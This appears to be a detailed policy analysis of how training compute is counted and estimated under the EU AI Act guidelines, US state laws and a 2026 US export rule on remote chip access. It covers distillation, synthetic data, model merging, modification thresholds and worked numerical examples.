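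Erben and colleagues would leave the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data out of a model's total, even when the data is private. They compare this data to text written by people, since many models can learn from that text and nobody counts the work of writing it as computation. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. An auditor would also struggle to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, or which model produced it.

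These are good practical objections, but the paper acknowledges a legal difficulty. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" with pre-training and fine-tuning among the activities that count towards the cumulative total, so the Commission could hardly have exempted all of it. The Commission's rule also doesn't distinguish between making private data and buying it, so a buyer has to count the operations the seller used to make it, and will need to ask for that figure in the contract.

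### Teachers and reward models

Distillation produces the largest disagreement. In its common form, a student model learns from a teacher model's scores for every possible next piece of text, which carry more information than the teacher's finished answer. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, divides the compute into that used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce those scores.

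When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the student's training compute counts under every framework. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it, which appears to count as private synthetic data or under the general rule. Erben and colleagues likewise count the compute used to generate the outputs but not the teacher's training, provided the teacher is fixed and only supplies outputs.

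*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count the computation used to train a teacher model towards the total of any student model distilled from it. Its seven principles are meant partly to make thresholds harder to game, and developers could use distillation to stay below a threshold if the teacher's training did not count. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. As a share of the teacher's training computation, DistilBERT's total is at least 103% if the teacher is included and 3% if it is not, and the lower figure is a poor indication of what DistilBERT can do.

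The exclusion leaves a gap in the EU. A company could train a teacher with 5×10^25 operations, keep it for internal development, and release a student trained with 8×10^24. The teacher is not on the market, and the student is below the cut-off even if a modest amount of compute is added for running the teacher. The company would not have to notify for either model unless the Commission used its separate power to designate the student as a systemic risk.

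This affects California's law less, because a laboratory that trains a teacher with 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher. But if training the student took 4×10^25 operations, the student is not a frontier model, so releasing it does not trigger the duties for deploying one. And if the teacher belongs to somebody else, the student's developer may not be a frontier developer.

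Counting the teacher's compute also creates serious problems. Any company that trains a small student from that teacher with 10^23 operations would have a total just above 2×10^26, even though many of those students would be narrow or weak. The student's developer may also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher's training used. For example, Microsoft used text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o to train phi-4, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute.

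If a rule divided the teacher's computation equally among its students, a model's total could change after its training had ended. With four students, each would be assigned 1.5 of the 6.0 in the ledger, and the laboratory's model would total 11.9, including its synthetic data. Adding a fifth student would reduce each share to 1.2.

Erben and colleagues raise the more basic problem that even if a developer could show how much a teacher had improved its student, nobody has a reliable way to convert that improvement into operations. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would overstate what passed to the student, and counting none would understate it. A regulator would probably learn more from a separate entry for the teacher in an itemised report than from either total. A separate entry wouldn't settle when the teacher should trigger a duty, though, and the EU's gap for unreleased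 teachers seems too large to ignore.

Because of the exclusion, the guidelines also treat copying a model's weights differently from copying its behaviour. They count the computation behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. If the laboratory in the ledger had started from the teacher's weights, the 6.0 used to train the teacher would have counted in the EU. The laboratory trained on the teacher's outputs instead, so the only part of the teacher's computation that counts is the part used to produce those outputs.

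Reward models raise the same issue, though so far usually on a smaller scale. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues generally agree, but they would count the compute for both models when each improves the other in a single process. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one model produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and neither could reach its final state without the other.

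The open model Tülu 405B is an example of how small the directly attributable compute can be. Its developers had several models answer a set of questions, had another model grade the answers, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. This training and the reference scores it required took about 5×10^20 operations, compared with 4×10^25 for the original training. Tülu's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The 5×10^20 figure excludes the compute used to train the models that wrote and graded the answers.

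According to Epoch AI, grading could use more computation because laboratories may generate millions of answers to build a reward model. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If grading becomes a main source of ability, a total that excludes it will omit more of the computation that makes a model capable.

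### Merged weights

Developers can combine trained models by averaging their weights or by using several models as parts of a larger one. The EU guidelines count the computation behind all the weights that go into the result. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also does so when the developer trains the combined model further. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together are two models in one system, so their computation is counted separately. The brief does not settle whether to combine the totals when a developer averages two models and releases the result without further training.

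Adding the totals of two models built from the same base model counts the base model's training twice. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 6.0 units of computation, then uses 1.0 unit to make each of two specialised versions. Each version has a total of 7.0 units, and the two totals add up to 14.0. Erben and colleagues would count the shared 6.0 units only once, for a combined total of 6.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 8.0. The guidelines don't address this overlap, but counting the same operations twice would be hard to defend.

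For larger assemblies, the paper instead recommends counting only the computation used to train the largest component, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. Its example combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each input through only some of its parts. Adding the models' training computation would give 10^26 operations, but the recommended method gives exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the EU cut-off unless the developer trains the assembly further.

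They concede that a developer could use this to hide computation, and say regulators should reconsider if anyone does. The EU guidelines avoid the problem by counting all the computation in the weights' history. However, this can make a merged model look much more powerful than it is, which may discourage developers from merging models, a useful technique.

### Failed runs, evaluations and recomputation

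Failed experiments are the easiest exclusion to justify. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them because information from a discarded branch is not explicitly part of the final model. The EU guidelines similarly exclude work that helps only through what people learn from it. Without this exclusion, a careful laboratory that ran many small trials would have a higher total than a reckless one with an identical model.

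The principle also covers a run that breaks down partway. If training becomes unstable after 3.0 units of computation and the laboratory restarts from weights saved at 2.5, the first 2.5 units count towards the finished model's total, but the other 0.5 don't because the laboratory discarded the weights they produced. An outsider who looked only at chip use would see all 3.0 units, so the laboratory needs records of where it restarted.

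The guidelines exclude evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as long as they are purely diagnostic. This is sensible because diagnostic tests don't add to the model's capabilities, and counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. But if the developer turns failed test questions into training examples, the exclusion no longer applies, because the computation that produced them then contributes to the model's capabilities.

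Erben and colleagues warn against also exempting training aimed at safety. Such training is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and the same training can do both. If it were exempt, a developer could exclude a large part of its reinforcement learning from the total by describing it as safety work.

Recomputation can involve a large amount of computation. While a model processes a training example, it produces intermediate values that the computer needs later to work out how to adjust the weights. Storing these values takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them again. The Frontier Model Forum and the EU guidelines both leave the second calculation out of the total because it makes the model no more capable than storing the values would.

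The initial pass through the model accounts for about a third of ordinary training operations. Repeating all of it to save memory would raise the ledger's pre-training figure from 8.0 to about 10.7. California's statute refers to the computing power used to train a model and has no exception for repeated work, so on a literal reading a laboratory could cross 10^26 by saving memory this way. A court might well reject that result, but a short exclusion in the statute would have prevented the argument.

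### How much computation is near the boundary

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. At that time, a developer that used 8.0 units of compute for pre-training used at most about 8.9 units in total, so disputes over whether to count the rest rarely mattered.

Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computation in "reasoning" models, which use it to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training its base model. The ledger has a similar ratio, with 1.5 units of reinforcement learning to 8.0 of pre-training. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

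Generating synthetic data can take just as much compute. For phi-4, it used about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case. At that rate, the ledger's synthetic data would take 2.0 units instead of 0.9, and the total with synthetic data would be 11.5.

These shares determine how many developers the choice of rule affects. If generating synthetic data adds 1% to the compute used for a model's own training, the choice changes the outcome only for models whose own training used between about 9.9 and 10.0 units. If it adds 25%, that range widens to between 8.0 and 10.0 units.

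Reinforcement learning was also growing much faster than pre-training in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that started at a tenth of pre-training would match it in roughly four to seven months. Growth could not stay that fast for long after that, because another tenfold increase would multiply total training computation more than fivefold. But even much slower growth would make reinforcement learning a large part of the total. Most developers do not publish the split, so outside estimates rely on a handful of models, of which DeepSeek's are unusually well documented.

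The growth makes it more important to settle whether generating answers counts towards the total. Consider a model with 8.0 units of pre-training and 5.0 of reinforcement learning, of which 4.0 went into generating answers and 1.0 into updating the weights. Counting only the updates gives a total of 9.0 units, while counting both parts gives 13.0. A statute that names "reinforcement learning" should specify that it means the whole process.

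It also weakens one of the simplifications that Erben and colleagues propose. Developers could leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks for them. Erben and colleagues reason that thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten, so a 20% difference is too small to matter. That works well for a developer at 3.0 or 40.0 units, but near the cut-off, a model with a true total of 12.4 could appear as just under 10. In the ledger, reinforcement learning is 16% of the model's own training, so it might be left out of detailed tracking.

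Even a complete count treats all operations as equal, and Epoch AI doubts that this is reasonable. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably had the same base model and less than 10% extra computation for reasoning training, though the link between the two is a guess. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Some of that gain came from o1-high's longer reasoning when answering, but Epoch AI judges that spending the same extra computation on more pre-training would have barely changed the score.

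A rule could give reinforcement learning more weight, for example by counting each operation five times. The ledger's 1.5 units would become 7.5, and the model's own training would rise from 9.5 to 15.5. But the right multiplier probably depends on the strength of the base model and the quality of the reward model, and researchers have not measured how these interact, so any number a legislature chose today would be close to arbitrary.

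## Estimating operations and computing capacity

Once a developer knows which activities count towards a model's total, it has to estimate how many operations they used. It can base the estimate on the hardware or on the model itself. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes both methods and allows a provider to use any other, as long as the provider judges its estimate to be accurate within 30%. Two American rules, one now revoked, use computing capacity instead, which is the speed of the machines rather than the number of operations they have performed.

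### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

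The European Commission works through an example with an image generator that it calls Model B. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 processors, which is 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3×10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation:

C = 7.2×10^8 × 3×10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08×10^23

The annex rounds its estimate for Model B to 10^23, the cut-off for a general-purpose model. The unrounded estimate is just above the cut-off, but it assumes 50% utilisation. At 46%, it would be just below.

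If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster has more than one type of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of chips of each type.

Utilisation is probably the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. The formula uses the share of a chip's peak speed that is achieved, which in the EU should exclude recomputation. Common monitoring software uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which the chip is doing anything, and that can stay near 100% while the chip does arithmetic at less than half its peak speed.

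### Estimating from the model

The second method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In ordinary training, each piece of text goes through a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The total is the number of operations in each pair of passes times the number of pairs.

For large language models that use all their parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), known as dense models, this simplifies to

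C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four.

The official example is Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22

Model C in the annex has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total of 1.3×10^23 operations is above the 10^23 cut-off. Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. The developer of Model G ran the same 61 billion tokens through the model 164 times, so the number of training tokens (D) is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the data set for D instead would make the total 164 times too low.

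A developer knows P and D precisely, so this method avoids guessing at utilisation. It leaves out the work a language model does to compare each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the input. The guidelines treat this work as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the input's length in tokens. That test looks like a mistake, since any model with a billion parameters would pass it even with an input of several million tokens. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite for the formula uses the model's width in this test instead of its parameter count. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, typically in the thousands.

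By that paper's arithmetic, a model with a width of 8,000 and inputs of 8,000 tokens needs about a twelfth more operations than the formula gives. With inputs of 96,000 tokens, it needs twice as many as the formula gives. Developers have usually used such long inputs for only a small part of training, so the error over a whole run should be much smaller, but a developer near a threshold should check it.

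### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

In a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of parameters used for each token, not the total. For example, a model might have 600 billion parameters, use 40 billion of them for each token, and train on 15 trillion tokens.

- With the parameters in use: 6 × 4×10^10 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^24
- With all the parameters: 6 × 6×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 5.4×10^25

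The second figure is 15 times too high, and it would put the model above the EU's 10^25 cut-off when the model is well below it. The guidelines give the short formula only for dense models. Their general method gives the lower figure because it starts from the operations the chips perform.

Estimates for reinforcement learning need to count the operations used to generate answers separately from those used to train on them. Generating an answer takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, while training on it takes about six. If a dense model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of answers and its developer trains it on the best quarter of them, generation takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training about 1.5 × 10²⁴.

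- Writing: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2.0×10^24
- Training: 6 × 10^11 × 2.5×10^12 = 1.5×10^24
- Total: 3.5×10^24

If the developer applied the short formula only to the tokens it trained on, it would report 1.5×10^24 and miss more than half of the operations. If it applied the formula to every token the model wrote, it would report 6.0×10^24. The guidelines' general formula can lead to the higher figure because it multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full pass, which includes a backward pass that the model doesn't run when it writes tokens.

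The hardware method should use separate utilisation rates for training and text generation. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when they generate text, because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token. If half of a laboratory's chips train at 40% utilisation and the other half generate text at 10%, the average is 25%. Using 40% for all of them would overstate total operations by 60%.

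### Numerical precision

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Precision therefore does not change the architecture method's estimate, 6 × P × D. Under the hardware method, H has to be the peak speed for the format the developer used. A laboratory that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but entered the 16-bit speed would report half its true total.

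If a rule uses operations as a rough guide to ability, counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is better than giving 8-bit operations half the weight. Half weighting would let developers halve a model's total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, even though the finished model might be nearly as capable.

### The 30% margin and a borderline case

Consider a laboratory that runs 30,000 chips for 90 days at a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776×10^6 seconds, so

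C = 3×10^4 × 7.776×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.3×10^25

The estimate is 7% below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, and small changes in the inputs move it across.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3×10^25 |
| 97 days instead of 90 | 1.01×10^26 |
| 44% utilisation instead of 40% | 1.03×10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, with the same utilisation | 1.9×10^26 |
| 95% "busy time" entered as utilisation by mistake | 2.2×10^26 |

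A 30% margin around the original estimate runs from 6.5×10^25 to 1.2×10^26, so an estimate that meets the EU's accuracy standard can't show whether the model is above or below 10^26.

In the EU, the model is more than nine times the 10^25 cut-off, so the margin makes no difference, but it matters for smaller models. The European Commission measures the 30% against the reported figure, so a provider whose model really took 1.2×10^25 operations could report 9.5×10^24 and still be within the margin. But the figure has to be the provider's best judgement, and the provider is expected to document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and doesn't change the threshold. Providers must also give the estimate to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

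California's definition of a frontier model uses the same cut-off as New York's and Illinois's, but specifies no margin or method of estimation. Whether a model is covered therefore depends on the true total of operations, however hard that is to establish. If the laboratory's errors follow a normal distribution and the 30% margin covers 95% of them, a model estimated at 9.3×10^25 operations has about a 32% chance of being above 10^26. A cautious laboratory would prepare to comply, or would stop the run early enough to leave some room below the cut-off.

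Much of this uncertainty should disappear by the end of training. The laboratory can then take the number of tokens processed from its logs and use it with the model's design to calculate the number of operations. The Commission cites estimates made before training is complete as one reason providers need a margin. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from disagreement about which operations count.

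### Estimates by outsiders

Outsiders can use the architecture method whenever a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens. For example, Meta has said it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6×10^25 operations, close to the 4×10^25 that Epoch AI uses for the same training run.

Most leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders have to infer them from reports about chips, dates and costs, and the errors multiply. If an analyst knows only that the laboratory in the borderline case used 25,000 to 35,000 chips for 70 to 110 days at 30% to 45% utilisation, the estimate ranges from 4.5×10^25 to 1.5×10^26 operations, more than a threefold difference.

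Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, and another 126 that possibly did, by the time the EU's guidelines came out in July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. So nearly two in five of the candidates were uncertain. A regulator can use outside estimates to decide which developers to ask, but not to settle a dispute over a model whose compute is within a factor of two or three of a threshold.

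### Counting capacity: the 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for computing clusters as well as its 10^26-operation threshold for models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a qualifying cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in 2025.

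This threshold used only N and H from the hardware formula. It didn't depend on how long the cluster ran, how well its owner used it or which models it trained, so an official could check it from a list of equipment. But the order didn't specify a numerical precision. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit arithmetic and about half as many with 8-bit arithmetic.

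A developer could also pass one of the order's two thresholds without passing the other. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the cluster threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The laboratory with 30,000 chips had a peak capacity of 3×10^19 operations per second, less than a third of that threshold, but it would have passed 10^26 operations if it had trained for only a week longer than its planned 90 days.

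### The export rule of November 2026

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also counts capacity, but it counts what a data centre supplies to certain customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, and this one is meant to stop them from renting large numbers of those chips in other countries.

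The rule requires a supplier to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. A supplier that is aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing it. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.

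TPP stands for total processing performance. As National Law Review (2026) explains, a chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. The factor of two is there because each such operation is a multiplication and an addition. For an H100,

16-bit arithmetic: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

8-bit arithmetic: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

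The chip therefore has the same score in either format, whereas the EU's guidelines would count twice as many operations for an hour of 8-bit work at the same utilisation. Each approach suits its purpose, because an export rule rates a chip before anyone knows how the customer will use it, while a training threshold applies to work done on a particular model.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A data centre passes 12 million with 758 H100s, or with five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 newer chips. This capacity is small relative to the training thresholds. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5×10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 2023 cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, chips with that capacity would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

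The threshold also has no time window. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, with access to 12.7 million TPP, and performs about 2.7×10^22 operations at 40% utilisation. If it rents 700 H100s for three years, it stays below the threshold, with access to 11.1 million TPP, but performs about 2.6×10^25 operations, almost a thousand times as many. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set an annual limit, allowing shipments of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, but the Bureau never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

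### Whose capacity to add together

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Five sites that each supply 200 H100s to the same Chinese company provide about 3.2 million TPP each. If the sites are linked, their total is 15.8 million and the rule applies. The 2023 executive order would have counted each site separately, because it required the machines to be in one place.

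The rule is less clear when a data centre has several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule does not clearly resolve whether to add the two amounts. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, and the threshold concerns what the data centre provides, both of which favour adding them. An operator that counts each customer separately is taking a considerable risk.

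The rule can also cover capacity that reaches a restricted company indirectly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), its preamble includes a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, a developer in Singapore might rent 2,000 H100s, which total 31.7 million TPP, and sell access to its model to hundreds of businesses, one of them Chinese. Whether the rule applies could depend on how much of that capacity is "for" the Chinese customer, and a chip count gives no natural way to divide it.

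The Bureau also applies a second test, based on a 2023 control. A licence is required if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. The two tests identify different data centres. The table assumes that one Chinese company rents H100s from a single site.

| H100s at the site | H100s the company rents | TPP supplied | Share of the site | Test it meets |
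|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | 50% test |
| 1,200 | 800 | 12.7 million | 67% | both |
| 10,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 8% | 12 million threshold |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 7% | neither |

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a later change in use can bring a data centre's existing chips under the rule. An operator that raises a Chinese customer's share from 700 H100s to 800 therefore needs a licence. It could also need one if a Chinese group bought one of its existing customers, because the customer's ultimate parent would change. The rule exempts computing that a data centre supplies exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter submits a report.

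Data centres that already served restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. For these data centres, the rule refers to a "significant volume of compute power" but, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, does not expressly define the phrase. The 12 million figure is the obvious candidate for that volume, but it appears in a different paragraph of the rule. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key issues in public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

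The Bureau's authority over rented computing is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that providing computational capacity was not subject to export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 control always covered such services when they were for a restricted company. If so, some data centre operators have been breaking the rule for three years, and the 50% test applies to contracts they signed when the published advice was that the regulations did not cover such services.

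## When a modified model counts as a new model

After releasing their models, developers train them further, shrink them and sell the result under a higher version number. Other companies do the same with weights they have downloaded. The EU's guidelines use different criteria for when a changed model counts as a new one, depending on whether the original developer or someone else changed it.

### Changes by the original provider

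The European Commission's guidelines treat all development by a provider, or on its behalf, after the start of a model's large pre-training run as part of the same model. For example, a provider might pre-train a model with 3×10^25 operations and release it in June, then add 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in November and sell the result as version 2. Both versions count as one model, with a total of 5×10^25 operations. The provider must update its documentation and keep assessing the risks, but the guidelines do not require a second notification because the total has grown. If the provider had instead used the 2×10^25 operations for a new pre-training run, it would have a second model, which would need its own documentation, risk assessment and notification.

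The European Commission originally planned a different rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A provider's change to its own model would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute at which the relevant duties begin. For the systemic-risk duties that was roughly 3×10^24 operations, so the November update would have created a distinct model. The Commission dropped this test from the final guidelines, explaining that distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

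The broad definition probably weakens risk assessment less than it seems to, because providers must assess risk throughout a model's life. It affects deadlines more, because the extra time for models released before August 2025 covers a model's entire lifecycle. A provider could therefore release a heavily retrained version of a June 2025 model in November 2026 and still have nine months before the August 2027 deadline. Another company that makes a large change to the same model gets less time. The law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes such a model, but only for its own modification.

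An update can also end an exemption without creating a new model. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that a model above 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Further training that makes the model much more capable would presumably be such a change.

### Changes by another company

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

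This threshold is very high. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so for a dense language model, the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute equals the ratio of the amounts of training data. To pass the threshold with the largest Llama 3.1 model, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. The preference training that produced Tülu 405B from that model fell short of the threshold by a factor of roughly 27,000.

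The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the size of a model would not affect how much anyone can change it before it counts as a new model. Training on the same amount of data takes ten times as many operations for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would be stricter for large models. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the relative threshold today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

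A modifier that becomes a provider usually has limited duties. Its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

It can be unclear who modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model through its provider's interface, supplying the data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the company or the provider made the modification. If the provider made it, the change belongs to the original model and the one-third test does not apply. The Commission's AI Office has since published further answers, which also refer to operational control, according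 to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### When nobody knows the original figure

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

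Suppose company A trains a model with 3×10^25 operations and company B modifies it with 0.9×10^25. If B knows A's figure, its threshold is 1×10^25, so it is not a provider. If B can neither learn nor estimate A's figure, its threshold is 3.3×10^24. B's modification used 2.7 times that amount, so B would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks, even though it did the same work in both cases.

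| Original training compute | Line if the figure is known | Line if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25, systemic risk | 1×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 6×10^24, no systemic risk | 2×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 3×10^23, no systemic risk | 1×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |

In the second row, not knowing the original model's training compute lowers the modifier's threshold by a factor of 60. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for that figure before signing a licence. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) advises original providers to consider what their licences should require of modifiers, but the modifier in this example needs information from the provider more urgently.

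Even an estimate may not show which side of the line B is on. If B estimates A's total at 3×10^25 with a 30% margin, the true figure could be from 2.1×10^25 to 3.9×10^25. The line, at one third of that figure, could then be from 0.7×10^25 to 1.3×10^25, a range that includes B's 0.9×10^25.

The type of original model also affects which of the modifier's operations count, because those spent generating private synthetic data count only if the original is a systemic-risk model. If a modifier of the 6×10^24 model in the table uses 1.5×10^24 operations to generate private training text and 1×10^24 to train on it, only the 1×10^24 training operations count, which is half the model's threshold of 2×10^24. Counting the synthetic data would put the total above the threshold.

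The consultation text had a further test for modifications that push a smaller model past 10^25 operations. The modifier would have had the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, the original model's total. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, supported this test because it stopped companies from escaping the duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines omit it. Suppose the original model took 8×10^24 operations and the modifier adds 2.5×10^24. The combined total is 1.05×10^25, but the modification used just under a third of the original's compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the indicative test, and the original model's total is still 8×10^24. The Commission could argue that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it would have to show this with evidence other than the compute figures.

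### A second modifier

Now suppose company C takes B's modified model and adds another 0.9×10^25 operations, and everyone knows all the figures. The guidelines compare C's modification with "the original model" but do not specify whether that means A's model or B's.

| Reading | Compute compared | Line | Is C a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model is the original, and only C's work counts | 0.9×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 | no |
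| B's model is the original | 0.9×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | no |
| A's model is the original, and all changes since then count | 1.8×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 | yes |

If B's model is the original, each modification raises the threshold for the next one. Three successive modifiers could each use just under a third of the computation already behind the model, multiplying the total by almost 4/3 each time and taking it from 3×10^25 to about 7.1×10^25. More than half of the computation would then have come from companies that are not providers.

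The last reading fits the Commission's reasoning best. The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that A cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk, and A cannot foresee the combined effect of two strangers' modifications any better than the effect of one. B's result also has no provider of its own, which makes it an odd starting point. But this reading makes C responsible for a change that was half B's, and B had no duty to keep records that C could use. C can also reasonably argue that only its own work counts, because the guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification".

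The question would be easier to answer if B had become a provider, for example because it could not estimate A's figure. B would then have documented its modification and assessed the risks of the resulting model, so measuring C's change from B's model would leave no gap in documentation or risk assessment.

### Fixed amounts and developers' own criteria

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set fixed thresholds for when a fine-tuned model counted as new. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models would have produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original, and some of the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

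| Original training compute | EU line for a modifier | Line in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 | 1×10^25 | original not covered |
| 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
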